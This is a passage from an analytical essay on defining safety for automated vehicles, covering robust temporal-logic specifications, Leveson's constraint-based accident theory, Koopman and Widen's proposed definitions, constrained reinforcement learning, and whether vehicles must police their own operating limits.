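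Suppose the van drives 3,000 hours a year, and the rain is above the limit in three of them. The guarantee then covers 99.9% of its driving. But if the van is 1,000 times as likely to hit someone in an hour of heavy rain as in an ordinary hour, about half of these collisions will occur in the remaining 0.1%. If a whole fleet drives in one town, a single cloudburst could also put every van outside the guarantee at once.

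### Repairing the formula

Researchers in reactive synthesis have tried to keep the benefits of assumptions without allowing arbitrary behaviour when the assumptions fail. Bloem and colleagues list four goals for a controller. A → G secures only the first, "Be Correct". The others are "Don't be Lazy", which means keeping the guarantees as well as possible when assumptions fail; "Never Give Up", which means continuing to try when success is uncertain; and "Cooperate", which means helping the environment meet the assumptions. Bloem and colleagues reviewed the existing methods and found that each fell short on at least one goal.

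One approach is to make the guarantee hold despite a limited number of violations of the assumptions about the environment. *Resilience to intermittent assumption violations in reactive synthesis* (Ehlers and Topcu, 2014) constructs "*k*-resilient" controllers, whose guarantees hold as long as no more than *k* violations occur between calm periods and those periods are long enough for the system to recover. With *k* = 2, the van would have to get through two moments of excessive rain without a collision, provided that enough permitted weather followed. This strong guarantee is possible only if the van has some capability to spare.

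Other methods allow the guarantee itself to fail, within limits. *Synthesizing Robust Systems with RATSY* (Bloem, Gamauf and colleagues, 2012) describes a tool whose controllers commit only a finite number of safety violations if the environment also commits only a finite number. A few missed requests may be tolerable for a controller that handles requests from other software, but the same limit would allow the van a hundred collisions. *Synthesizing robust systems* (Bloem, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2014) sets a stricter requirement, that the system return to normal with as few errors as possible.

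Tabuada and Neider (2015), in *Robust Linear Temporal Logic*, changed the logic instead. Linear temporal logic is a formal language for statements about what happens over time, such as "the rain always stays within the limit". Ordinarily such a statement is either true or false. Tabuada and Neider gave it five possible values, from best to worst:

1. The rain always stays within the limit.
2. It exceeds the limit at finitely many moments, and then never again.
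3. It is within the limit infinitely often and above it infinitely often.
4. It is within the limit at only finitely many moments.
5. It is never within the limit.

The implication is fully true only if the guarantee's value is at least as good as the assumption's. For example, if the rain exceeds the limit only finitely many times, the van's collisions must also stop eventually. Designers can use their existing specifications without supplying costs or error scores, but checking them takes more computation. For a formula with ten parts, the bound on the number of states in the checking machinery grows from roughly 10 × 2¹⁰ (about 10,000) to roughly 10 × 5¹⁰ (nearly 100 million). *Being correct is not enough* (2021) identifies a part of the logic for which smaller machinery is enough.

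For a van, however, these values measure the wrong thing. They depend on how often the rain exceeds the limit, not by how much, so 11 mm per hour is as bad as 50. They are also defined over an endless future. If cloudbursts return every summer forever, the rain has the third value, and the implication would still be fully true even if the van had collisions every summer.

Later work extends the logic. *Robustness-by-Construction Synthesis* (2022) uses it to build controllers that adapt to the environment while running. *Robust Probabilistic Temporal Logics* (Zimmermann, 2023) adds probabilities, and *Robust Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* (2023) covers groups of agents whose opponents may depart slightly from what the group assumed.

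Some methods have the system itself detect the violation. Wong, Ehlers and Kress-Gazit (2014), in *Correct High-level Robot Behavior in Environments with Unexpected Events*, give robots built-in recovery moves and revise the assumptions when observations contradict them. The RSS work on safety architectures pairs the main driving software with a simpler controller, which takes over when the gap becomes too small. This protects against bad decisions by the main software, but not necessarily against a false assumption. If the switching rule uses a braking figure that is wrong for the wet road, the simpler controller may take over too late.

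Bloem and colleagues also describe a method by Li and colleagues in which the controller calls a human operator before it reaches a state where it might fail. This suits an aircraft with a pilot. The van has remote staff who answer requests, but none of them can take over driving immediately, so its own software must get it to safety.

### A stronger specification

These ideas suggest a specification with three parts:

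1. While A holds, G holds.
2. If A fails, the system detects this within a set time, *d*.
3. Within a further set time, *r*, the system reaches an acceptable state and stays there until it is safe to resume.

For the van, the acceptable state might be parked clear of traffic. Suppose its rain gauge registers each 0.2 mm of rain. At 20 mm per hour, that much falls in 36 seconds, so *d* could be 40 seconds. If *r* is 20 seconds, the van must be parked within a minute of the rain passing the limit.

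A van still driving five minutes into the cloudburst fails this specification whether or not it hits anyone, although the original formula would have been true throughout.

But the van could hit the cyclist 20 seconds after the rain passes the limit without having violated any of the three parts. At 36 km/h, it could travel up to 600 metres in the minute it has to detect the rain and park. The maker therefore needs a margin. For example, it could set the official limit at 10 mm per hour only if the van can avoid collisions for at least a minute in rain of up to 40 mm per hour. This adds a second guarantee, which assumes that the rain stays within the higher limit.

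The stronger specification also works only for assumptions that someone has written down. If A mentions only rain, spilled diesel or two people carrying a wardrobe across the road do not violate A. Part 1 therefore still requires the van to avoid a collision, which it may be unable to do. If the designers add "no diesel on the road" to A, they need a sensor that can detect diesel before the van skids on it, which a rain gauge cannot do.

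The conditions that make the van's driving fail can also make detection and response fail. A cloudburst that blinds the cameras may also keep the van from finding a place to park. A flooded street may have nowhere to park, and some events, such as a landslide onto the road, leave no time to respond.

The maker can deal with some of this by stating a wider assumption for the response, such as that the rain stays below 40 mm per hour, the van can still detect the edge of the road, and there is somewhere to stop within 200 metres. That assumption fails too if the rain reaches 60 mm per hour, so the maker could then require a simpler response, such as braking to a halt in the lane with the hazard lights on. Even this relies on working brakes and on the driver behind seeing the lights.

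## Safety as meeting a set of constraints

The van's three-part specification is a list of limits on its behaviour, known as safety constraints. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, built a general theory of accidents on such constraints. Koopman and Widen's definition of safety also centres on them, but uses them differently.

### Accidents as failures of control

In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), Leveson argues that accidents can happen when every part works, and that the traditional explanation of an accident as a chain of failures misses them. In such a chain, a valve might stick, causing the pressure to rise until a pipe bursts. One of her examples of an accident without failed parts is a chemical reactor in England, where a computer controlled the flow of catalyst into the reactor and of water into a condenser. The constraint was that water must be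 flowing whenever the catalyst started to flow, so the software had to open the water valve first. Opening the catalyst valve first would endanger the plant even if the computer and both valves were working properly.

On this theory, accidents happen because constraints are not adequately enforced, which makes safety a control problem, like keeping a room at a steady temperature. A controller, whether a person or a machine, needs a goal, a way to act on the system, a way to find out its state, and a model of how it behaves. For the van in rain, these would be the 10 mm limit, the brakes and steering, a rain gauge, and knowledge of how water affects braking distances. If one is missing, the controller can't reliably enforce the limit. NASA's Mars Polar Lander could control its descent, but its software treated sensor noise as a sign that it had landed.

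Under this theory, accident investigators look for missing constraints. In 2016, a Tesla using the company's Autopilot feature drove into a lorry that was crossing a Florida highway, and the Tesla's driver died. Tesla's first account was that neither Autopilot nor the driver noticed the white trailer against a bright sky. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) instead describes constraints that were missing, including one that would have prevented drivers from disengaging for long periods and another that would have restricted the vision system to places where its errors could not create a hazard.

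The 2014 explosion at Shell's Moerdijk chemical plant in the Netherlands shows that an accident may happen even when very little breaks. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) describes how operators restarting a reactor warmed it with ethylbenzene, which everyone believed could not react with the catalyst. It reacted and produced gas. An automatic system then closed the gas outlet to keep liquid out of the flare, as its designers intended, and the pressure rose until the reactor exploded. Earlier tests had shown that the catalyst was harmless in ethylbenzene, but its composition had since changed and nobody had repeated the tests.

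Leveson therefore defines risk by how well the controls can enforce the constraints, rather than by probability and severity. This focuses engineers on what they can fix before anyone is hurt. But risk defined this way has no unit, so it is hard to compare two fleets or decide whether another sensor is worth its price. Koopman and Widen keep probability in their definition of risk and treat risk as one of several things a constraint can limit.

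### Koopman and Widen's definitions

In the slides for *What's Missing From Computer-Based System Safety?* (2025), Koopman proposes six linked definitions that build from loss to acceptable safety.

| Term | Definition, in brief | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | Any adverse outcome, including injury, damage to property, the environment or the system itself, and harm to society at large | A van that blocks a fire engine causes a loss even if it touches nobody |
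| Risk | The probability of a loss, or of a pattern of losses, combined with how much the consequences matter to stakeholders | Ten minor crashes outside one school can matter more than ten scattered across the town |
| Safety constraint | A limit that stakeholders' requirements place on risk or on another aspect of the system | The limit need not be on risk: "stop fully at stop signs" qualifies |
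| Safety engineering | A methodical process of ensuring that the system meets all its constraints throughout its life | The work continues after release, using feedback from the road |
| Safety case | An argument, backed by evidence, that this work has ensured the system meets a comprehensive set of constraints | The argument is about meeting limits, with no clause about a given environment |
| Acceptable | Meets all safety constraints, as a safety case shows | A good overall risk figure is not enough |

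Some of the changes are in the notes to the definitions. A loss counts no matter who is to blame. If other drivers rear-end the van twice as often as they rear-end ordinary vans, those crashes are losses, even if the other driver is legally at fault each time. A consequence can also be so serious that it matters however improbable it is.

Koopman and Widen also require the safety case to be "sound", where UL 4600 uses "valid". In logic, an argument is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, and sound only if the premises are also true. A valid argument for a van's safety may rest on the premises that the van stops in time on any road where it can brake at 5 m/s², and that every road in town allows such braking. If one street is too oily for that, the second premise is false and the argument is unsound.

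The older definitions of safety, the absence of unreasonable risk and a positive risk balance, can both be included as constraints. Koopman and Widen's *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2024) suggests what a full list might contain. An automated vehicle should cause less harm than human drivers do in comparable vehicles and conditions, and shift no net risk onto vulnerable groups. It should almost never drive in a way that would be negligent for a human driver. Its makers should follow the industry's safety standards, reduce the risk of each dangerous behaviour separately, and address ethical concerns such as who takes the blame when a test vehicle crashes.

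### A total or a list of limits

Mathematically, the two approaches set different problems. Let *x* be a design, and let *R*₁(*x*), *R*₂(*x*) and so on be the risks it creates for different groups. Minimising total risk means choosing *x* to make

*w*₁*R*₁(*x*) + *w*₂*R*₂(*x*) + … + *wₙRₙ*(*x*)

as small as possible, where each *w* is the weight given to one group's risk. Meeting constraints means finding any *x* for which

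*g*₁(*x*) ≤ *c*₁, *g*₂(*x*) ≤ *c*₂, …, *gₘ*(*x*) ≤ *cₘ*

Each *g* is a quantity that somebody cares about, and each *c* is its limit. Many designs may meet all the limits, or none may. In the first problem, a large enough gain in one term makes up for a loss in another, but in the second, a design that exceeds any limit fails, however well it does on the rest.

Suppose that human drivers cause ten deaths per billion miles, two of them pedestrians, and that a company has two candidate designs.

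| | Pedestrian deaths | Other deaths | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Design A | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Design B | 2 | 4 | 6 |

Design A halves the total, so it easily passes a test of net risk, and minimising the total would select it. But it doubles pedestrian deaths. If one constraint is that pedestrians must be no worse off than with human drivers, the limit is two, and only B passes.

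Giving pedestrian deaths a higher weight in the sum limits how much they can rise, but with any finite weight, a reduction in other deaths can still offset some increase. If each pedestrian death counts as four, human drivers score 8 + 4 × 2 = 16 and design A scores 1 + 4 × 4 = 17, so A now fails. But a design with 3.9 pedestrian deaths and no others would score 15.6 and pass, although it nearly doubles pedestrian deaths.

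Choosing B over A to satisfy the constraint results in one extra death per billion miles. If B did not exist, the constraint would leave human drivers on the road and result in five extra deaths per billion miles. Anyone who thinks that only the number of deaths matters will find this perverse, and Koopman and Widen concede that some constraints may reduce net safety.

They defend this partly by predicting that the public will not accept such a trade. They quote the researcher Noah Goodall, who wrote that a vehicle that kills 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 more pedestrians "may not be acceptable". They also cite a European Commission ethics report, under which no category of road user should face more harm, even if the total falls. There is also a moral argument, that pedestrians would bear an extra risk so that other people could travel more safely. We find that persuasive for a doubling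 of deaths but much less so for a rise of 1%. Whoever sets the limit at 2 rather than 2.02 is still making a trade-off, but openly and before anyone chooses a design.

Constraints can also reveal problems that a total hides. Newer equipment can make automated cars look safer than older cars even when their software is mediocre. Koopman and Widen call the extreme case a "risk subsidy". Suppose automated cars have 10% fewer deaths than the national fleet, entirely because of automatic emergency braking, but each is more dangerous with the automation on than when a person drives it. They would pass a comparison with the average car but fail a constraint that the automation be no worse than a person driving the same car.

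Narrower limits are harder to check, however. By the formula used earlier for deaths in general, a fleet would have to drive about 1.5 billion miles without a pedestrian death to show, with 95% confidence, that it met a limit of two per billion miles. For years, makers would have to rely on data from injuries, near misses and tests. Constraints on behaviour are easier to check, because one drive past a stop sign can reveal a violation.

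### The rolling-stop recall

A 2022 Tesla recall involved such a rule. In October 2020, the company had released software that let some cars roll through junctions where every approach has a stop sign. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), which Tesla submitted, a car could do this at up to 5.6 mph (9 km/h) if the driver had enabled the function. The car also had to detect no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists near the junction, visibility had to be sufficient, and every road into the junction needed a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

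Tesla met the regulator twice in January 2022 and decided on a recall the day after the second meeting. The recall covered 53,822 vehicles, and a software update disabled the function. Tesla knew of no crashes, injuries or deaths connected with the function.

The conditions amounted to a risk assessment at each junction, similar to the one many human drivers make when they roll through because they see nobody coming. But the car's assessment depended on its own perception. If the software failed to detect a cyclist, the car could treat the junction as clear and keep rolling. Always stopping would give the car more time to detect the cyclist, and the cyclist more time to notice the car's mistake.

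Koopman and Widen imagine a study showing that rolling stops improve safety overall by reducing rear-end collisions. They think people would still regard a car that breaks traffic law by design as an unreasonable risk. In their other paper, they advise manufacturers who find a traffic law too strict to lobby for a change. They also point out that courts judge a driver on the case at hand, so saving 1,000 lives does not excuse a homicide.

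The recall shows that a feature can be withdrawn for breaking a traffic rule before it has hurt anyone, and without a calculation of net harm. It is an imperfect test of the theory, because nobody had shown that rolling stops had a net benefit that the rule would have to override. The recall report also justifies the decision by saying that entering a junction without stopping may increase the risk of a collision. Someone who defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk could therefore also cite the recall as support.

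### Constraints in machine learning

Reinforcement learning researchers have a formal version of the same idea. They train a program by letting it try actions and receive rewards, so that it gradually learns a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each state. They usually model this as a Markov decision process. It consists of the possible states and actions, a reward for each action in each state, a starting point, and a transition model, *P*, which gives the probability of moving from one state to another after each action.

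A constrained Markov decision process adds costs and limits. The task is to find the policy *π* that solves

maximise E[total reward] subject to E[total cost *i*] ≤ *κᵢ* for every cost *i*

where E means the expected value, or long-run average. The van might earn a reward for each parcel it delivers and incur a cost of 1 for each collision. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the standard term "feasible" for a policy whose expected cost is within the limit. Among feasible policies, the best one delivers the most parcels, and no number of parcels can make up for exceeding the limit.

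Koopman recommends the same order. In an interview with Autonomous Vehicle International, he said developers should first meet every constraint and could then optimise whatever they like, including profit.

Limiting only the expected cost is a rather weak constraint. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) gives the example of a chemical process that must stay below a maximum temperature. A limit on expected cost keeps the average cost of overheating low over many runs but does not forbid overheating in any one of them. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven types of constraint, some of them stricter. One limits the probability of ever entering an unsafe state, and another requires the cost to stay within its limit at every step with probability 1.

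A constraint on the expected number of collisions also limits the probability of a collision, because the probability of at least one can never exceed the expected number. For example, a van expected to have no more than 0.01 collisions a year has at most a 1% chance of having any that year.

All these expectations and probabilities depend on *P*, which describes the environment. Suppose the van's limit is 0.01 collisions a year. It drives 3,000 hours a year, and its chance of a collision is one in a million in an ordinary hour and one in a thousand in an hour of heavy rain. If the model includes three hours of heavy rain a year, the expected number of collisions is

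2,997 × 0.000001 + 3 × 0.001 ≈ 0.006

and the policy is feasible. With ten hours of heavy rain, the figure is about 0.013, and the same policy in the same van breaks the same limit. Even a guarantee with probability 1 covers only what the model treats as possible.

*Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) notes that work on constrained learning often assumes a fixed environment, while real robots age and break. *Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees* (Ganguly and Ghosh, 2025) studies one remedy, which is to require the policy to meet its limit under every model in a set around a central one, including the worst. If the set allows up to seven hours of heavy rain a year, the van just passes, at 0.00999, but a year with ten hours is still outside the set.

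Defining safety as a set of constraints does not remove the need for assumptions about the environment. Leveson's theory, for example, treats safety as something that arises when a system's parts interact "within a given environment". Koopman and Widen's removal of the environment clause from the safety case is a separate step that needs its own argument.

### Testing the definition

If safety means meeting a set of constraints, a van that never leaves the depot is probably acceptably safe, since it hits no pedestrians and runs no stop signs. This is less of a problem than it seems, because usefulness belongs in the objective of a constrained optimisation. The parked van meets every limit but ranks below any other acceptable van that delivers a parcel.

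San Francisco's fire department reported 74 incidents of robotaxis interfering with its work, and some robotaxis had stopped because they could not handle a situation safely. Under Koopman and Widen's definition of loss, delaying a fire engine counts against a robotaxi even if it stopped for this reason. They suggest rules such as requiring robotaxis to leave the traffic lanes when a fire engine with its siren on is nearby, and to stay off a road where another robotaxi is already stuck.

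Constraints can also conflict. Nolte and colleagues point out that the German rules forbid impeding traffic and, read literally, also forbid any danger to life and limb. A vehicle that stands still to avoid endangering anyone can break the rule against impeding traffic. Similarly, a van that must always obey road markings may be unable to make room for an ambulance.

When limits conflict, no design can meet them all, and the definition has no rule for choosing which one to relax. Stakeholders have to replace absolute demands with numbers, write exceptions or rank the constraints. German law already prioritizes protecting human life above all else when some harm is unavoidable, although Nolte and colleagues are unsure whether this legally permits wider trade-offs. A weighted sum always produces an answer, but the conflict can then be settled by weights that few people outside the company will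 see. We would rather discover the contradiction while people can still rewrite the rules.

A harder objection to answer is that somebody has to decide who the stakeholders are. If the van's maker consults only its customers and its insurer, the list may contain nothing about cyclists. Other definitions also leave the choice to someone. The American military's safety standard names an authority that accepts risk, while a white paper by several car companies requires the remaining risk to be acceptable to the developer as well as to law and society. Koopman and Widen think the white paper gives developers too much say. Their own definition implicitly requires somebody to identify the people losses might affect, but it does not give those people a vote.

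This matters most for people with little influence. Eleven of the 74 incidents in San Francisco happened in or near the Tenderloin, a small, poor district with an unusually high number of emergency calls. Its residents had a clear interest in how robotaxis behave around fire engines, but a company drawing up its own list of constraints might not have thought to ask them. A company could otherwise meet every constraint by writing very few, so regulators could set a minimum list and require the safety case to state whom the company consulted.

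Public roads produce too many kinds of rare surprises for anyone to write a constraint for each. If there are 10,000 kinds and each occurs once in ten million miles, a fleet will meet one of them every thousand miles on average. A limit on injuries makes separate constraints unnecessary because it covers an injury from any cause, including causes that no engineer thought of. However, the evidence needed to show that the van will stay within the limit remains open-ended.

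New constraints will also appear after the van is on the road, for instance when a court decides a new kind of case. Koopman and Widen consider it unreasonable to expect designers to assess every such risk in advance, so their definition of safety engineering covers the system's whole life. A van could therefore become unacceptable without any change to the van itself, which may be awkward for a manufacturer who wants a certificate. The Moerdijk plant should likewise have reassessed whether its reactor was safe when it adopted a new catalyst.

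### Are new definitions necessary?

Nolte and colleagues share many of Koopman and Widen's concerns but doubt that safety needs a new vocabulary. ISO 31000, a general risk management standard, defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". Objectives can include fairness, free-flowing traffic and respect for the law, so this definition already covers much more than injuries. As described earlier, Nolte and colleagues would widen the meaning of "harm" rather than introduce new terms.

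They also object to the word "loss", which in their view mainly moves the complexity from one term to another and describes the effects of harm rather than the harm itself. When a robotaxi blocks a street, for example, the harm would be the violation of people's interest in getting about, and public anger at robotaxis would be an effect. If both are called "losses", an engineer cannot tell from the term which to prevent or how much each matters.

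The criticism is partly right. Koopman and Widen define risk partly by how important the consequences are to stakeholders, so somebody still has to work out what stakeholders value. If "risk" can include patterns of harm, "absence of unreasonable risk" could also rule out design A, and much of the disagreement would be about terminology.

But the wording of a standard has practical effects. A manufacturer that follows ISO 26262 to the letter need consider only physical injury, not whether its vehicles block fire engines. Koopman and Widen argue that reading the old terms more broadly wouldn't solve this, because companies concerned mainly with compliance will choose whichever reading costs least, and because a standard should be clear without outside guidance. They seem right about the automotive standards, even if Nolte and colleagues are right that broader concepts exist elsewhere.

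Nolte and colleagues' view also differs from the constraint view in a way that better wording would not remove. They see trade-offs between values as unavoidable and want the law to encourage developers to document their reasons for them. Under their approach, a developer could choose design A and explain in writing why five fewer deaths in total justified two more among pedestrians. If safety required meeting a constraint on pedestrian deaths, that explanation would not affect whether design A counted as safe.

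## The argument that a definition of safety must include self-policing

Koopman and Widen replaced the risk threshold in the usual definition of safety with a set of constraints, which changes the kind of test a system has to pass. They also dropped the environment clause, which changes the conditions in which the system has to pass it. Either change is possible without the other, though people often discuss them as a single proposal.

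| | Limited to a specified environment | No environment clause |
|---|---|---|
| Risk threshold | UL 4600; the EU rules | ISO 26262's one-line definition; the American military standard |
| Constraints | Leveson's theory; the RSS driving rules | Koopman and Widen |

Risk thresholds that don't specify an environment are common but get little attention. "Absence of unreasonable risk" is one example. The American military standard aims for acceptable risk, and its definitions of safety and acceptable risk don't specify an environment either. Nor does a fleet's crash record. If the van hits a cyclist in rain of 20 mm per hour, the crash is added to the total whatever the van's approved limit was. In practice, the ODD or the safety case usually specifies the environment instead.

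Some rules mix the two forms. The draft UN rules are based on the absence of unreasonable risk, but Sidley quotes a provision that an automated system's driving "shall not cause a collision", which reads like a constraint.

The argument for self-policing is only about scope. Suppose the town allows the van one serious injury per ten million miles, in whatever weather it meets. A van that keeps driving through cloudbursts could fail that threshold even if no constraints had been set. A van could also meet fifty constraints that apply only in rain of up to 10 mm per hour, and still drive on through a cloudburst. Koopman gave Autonomous Vehicle International a list of what developers should get right before they optimise anything: net risk, risk transfer, negligent behaviour, specific dangerous behaviours, ethics and equity. A developer could satisfy every item on that list inside an ODD and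 have no plan for what the vehicle does when it leaves the ODD.

Koopman and Widen add constraints to the definition mainly because of law and ethics, and they drop the environment clause because a vehicle without a driver has to enforce its own limits.

### The argument in steps

Their case for dropping the clause is spread over several pages. Put in order, it runs roughly like this:

1. A safety claim limited to an environment does not cover anything outside it.
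2. A system in use will sometimes be outside it.
3. Something must therefore keep the system inside, or handle its exit.
4. A human used to do this.
5. With no human, the job falls to the system by default.

If the definition of safety leaves this job out, a system can meet the definition and still be dangerous.

It is hard to deny that a safety claim made for specified conditions covers only those conditions. According to *Assured Autonomy* (2020), an assurance argument is useful only in its intended context, which includes the environment and the assumptions behind the reasoning. If a claim covers rain of up to 10 mm per hour, tests at that limit probably provide some evidence about driving in 11 mm, since rain doesn't change abruptly at the limit. But the maker has made no claim about 11 mm, so nobody can hold it to one. The argument's other steps are more open to dispute.

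### How often a system is outside its environment

A machine can go beyond a written limit without any fault or recklessness. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026), a University of York guide for people who prepare safety cases, gives several examples. A flash flood covers the road. Lane closures after an accident force a car onto a minor road, though it can drive itself only on motorways. A gale blows a drone out to sea. A farm robot that can work in rain but not snow meets sleet, and its limit does not specify whether sleet counts as rain or snow.

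Surprises that nobody wrote down are harder to count, but some arithmetic shows why they matter. Suppose that there are 10,000 kinds of rare hazard on the roads and that a vehicle meets each kind once per 100 million miles on average. Each is rare enough to ignore. Together they arrive at a rate of

10,000 ÷ 100 million = one every 10,000 miles

The van's maker tests for ten million miles before launch. It can expect to meet any particular kind 0.1 times in that distance, so the chance of meeting it at least once is

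1 − e^(−0.1) ≈ 0.095

and the tests will reveal about 950 of the 10,000 kinds. Suppose the engineers fix all 950 perfectly. About 9,050 kinds remain, and they still arrive about once every 11,000 miles. After ten million miles of testing and 950 successful repairs, the average distance between surprises has grown by about a tenth.

If the same number of surprises instead came from only ten kinds, each occurring once per 100,000 miles, the engineers would see each kind about 100 times during testing and could fix them all before launch.

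*Software Risk and Autonomy* (Koopman, 2018) makes the same comparison with larger numbers. In its harder case, there are 100,000 kinds of surprise, each arriving once per 100 billion miles, so a fleet meets one every million miles on average. A billion miles of testing reveals 1% of them, and fixing those raises the average distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million. Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed, meaning that its rare events, though individually negligible, are too numerous to ignore as a group.

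Nobody knows how heavy the real tail is. A fleet that had driven 270 million miles, roughly Waymo's total, would have met about 93% of the 10,000 kinds in the first example, but only about 0.27% of the 100,000 kinds in Koopman's. A large company can handle the first situation by fixing each kind as its fleet meets it, but it can't handle the second that way. The maker of the delivery van, with a new fleet in one town, would struggle in both.

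The arithmetic is too pessimistic in one respect, because not every surprise leads to a crash. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) notes that a rare case need not be difficult, even if the developers never saw it. For example, a van may still brake for a pedestrian wearing a costume it has never encountered. But according to the same paper, it is impossible to anticipate all the rare cases in an open ODD.

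In other respects the arithmetic is too optimistic. It assumes that every repair works, but Koopman points out in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* that retraining sometimes fails to remove the problem. It also treats hazards as a fixed list, although many surprises are new combinations of ordinary things already in the training data, such as pedestrians, poles and stop signs. If a pedestrian rests a hand on the pole of a stop sign, a car should stop, let them cross and go. If the pole is loose and a road worker is holding it, the car should wait until the worker turns the sign round. The world also changes, and Koopman (2025) warns in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that old test miles may then lose their value even if the software stays the same. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) also treats testing alone as insufficient to demonstrate the very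 high reliability that automated vehicles need.

The heavy tail could mean that the van will leave its ODD, or that claims about the ODD rest on thin evidence. Two people carrying a wardrobe across a dry street illustrate the second reading. The van's ODD specifies only streets and rain, so they are inside it. The maker's claim therefore covers them, and if the van hits them, the claim was wrong.

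The tail supports the argument only if "environment" means the conditions that the engineers prepared the van for, whether or not these match the written limits. Koopman and Widen consider both meanings. They give the example of heavy rain on a day forecast to be sunny, which breaks a written limit. They also discuss limits that the designers never recognised, such as a vision system that fails to recognise construction workers because its training data contained too few people in yellow. In both cases, the van's makers have little reason to trust it in the conditions it has met. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) concludes that repeatedly driving, failing and fixing may never make such a vehicle acceptably safe, and that the vehicle also needs a way to detect when it has encountered something unexpected.

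### Does anything have to police the limit?

Self-policing is sometimes unnecessary. An airport shuttle that runs in a tunnel needs no rain gauge, because the tunnel keeps the rain out. A maker might also show that leaving the specified environment does little harm. Suppose a self-driving van is specified for drizzle but drives only slightly worse in a cloudburst. If cloudbursts filled three hours of its year, the town where it operates might reasonably accept the extra risk and let it keep driving.

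But the maker could show this only by finding out how the van behaves in a cloudburst. Its safety case would then cover heavy rain, and the clause limiting the case to 10 mm per hour would be redundant. So the third step is a little too strong. Somebody must keep the system inside its environment, handle its exit, or show that the exit is tolerable. All three require the maker to think about more than the specified environment.

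### What a driver did, and what a lift does

According to *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* (2021), the driver of a car with automation up to Level 2 is responsible whenever the car is outside its ODD or in a situation that its makers did not foresee. Koopman describes handling an unforeseen situation as a driver. He saw a person at the side of the road and a dog in the middle of it, with what looked like room to drive between them. Something seemed odd, so he slowed down to give himself time. The dog was standing on its hind legs, straining against a cable leash too thin for him to see. Had he driven on, he would have caught the leash and dragged the dog, and perhaps its owner, down the road. He avoided this without having a rule about dogs on their hind legs, because he noticed that the scene was strange.

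Still, not every machine has relied on a human to police its limits. When too many people get into a modern lift, a buzzer sounds, the doors stay open and the lift does not move until somebody gets out. This is self-policing, because the lift detects that it has passed a limit and responds acceptably without human judgement. Lifts have routinely done this for decades.

Self-policing is easy for the lift, though, because its limit is a single number that the designers chose in advance, and a sensor under the floor can measure the load directly before the lift sets off. Staying put with the doors open is also almost always a safe response.

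Like the lift's limit, the van's rain limit is a number that a sensor can measure. But the van may pass it halfway between two junctions at 36 km/h, when stopping could block an ambulance. There is also no sensor for wardrobes or dogs on invisible leashes. Driverless vehicles create a new need to police limits that nobody has listed, in the middle of the task, when no single response is always safe.

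The lift example is also awkward for Koopman and Widen's argument, because a specific requirement was enough to get overload sensors into lifts, without a new definition of safety.

### Could somebody else do it?

Koopman and Widen write that "some actor (by default the autonomous system)" has to keep a vehicle within its limits. Since the system is only the default, another actor could do this instead, and some of these arrangements are good.

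A map boundary is the simplest limit to enforce. If the van's route planner contains only the approved streets, the van will stay in its part of town more reliably than most human drivers would. This is the same kind of self-policing as the lift's, with a list of streets instead of a maximum load, but it doesn't stop the van from driving in unsuitable weather.

For rain, a dispatcher with radar might do better than a gauge on the van, because the dispatcher can see a cloudburst before it arrives and call in the whole fleet. Koopman and Widen permit this in a note to their definition, which allows the safety case to assign enforcement of the ODD to human operators "when appropriate". Their definition therefore requires somebody to police the limits and show that the arrangement works, but it requires the system to police itself only where nobody else can.

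The industry usually relies on remote staff to handle surprises. In 2024 Koopman and Widen called them an interim measure. In a later article, Koopman is less hopeful that the interim will end soon. He thinks robotaxis will need remote assistants for a long time to be viable for general use, except in highly constrained conditions.

Even with a human assistant, the vehicle must still police itself, because the first of the four conditions he names for assistance to work is that the vehicle can detect when it needs help. Machine-learning software tends to be overconfident about unfamiliar things, so the vehicle may drive into trouble without requesting help. The assistant must then understand the scene, have enough time and control to resolve it, and avoid mistakes that the vehicle cannot correct. Understanding a complicated scene may take tens of seconds. Hawkins and colleagues cite around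 35 seconds for a driver to stabilise the steering after taking over from an automated car, and at 36 km/h the van covers 350 metres in that time. A power cut may also make half the fleet request help at once.

A company could have someone watch every van continuously instead of relying on the vehicle's questions, but it would then be employing human supervisors again, only remotely. Hawkins and colleagues doubt this would work well, because monitoring is dull and people who do it often miss the moment to intervene.

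Regulators act too slowly to respond to a cloudburst. They can set the rain limit, suspend a permit after a crash, and decide who must police the limit, but somebody else has to police it when it rains.

The default is therefore weak for known limits that an outsider can observe, such as heavy rain or the edge of a district, but strong for surprises, which often only the van could detect in time.

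### Is safety in every environment possible?

If the definition doesn't specify an environment, the van apparently has to be safe in an earthquake, a landslide and rain of 60 mm per hour. No vehicle or driver could meet that demand.

Koopman and Widen ask for acceptable safety "regardless of the real-world environment", but they expect less than good driving outside the ODD. The vehicle should refuse to set out if conditions are beyond its limits, and respond reasonably if they change without warning. In rain of 60 mm per hour, the van does not have to deliver parcels, but it does have to stop somewhere sensible if it can.

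This makes the demand possible to meet, but now the difficulty is defining "acceptable". If it means "the best that this van can do", a van with weak brakes and no way to locate the kerb would pass even if its best response was poor. Koopman and Widen find a similar weakness in the British defence standard's rule that risks must be as low as reasonably practicable, because with a new technology there may be no practicable way to reduce the risk to a level that people will accept. The van's response therefore has to be good enough for the people around it, whatever the van is capable of. If the maker cannot build a van that responds this well, the van should not be in a town where cloudbursts are normal.

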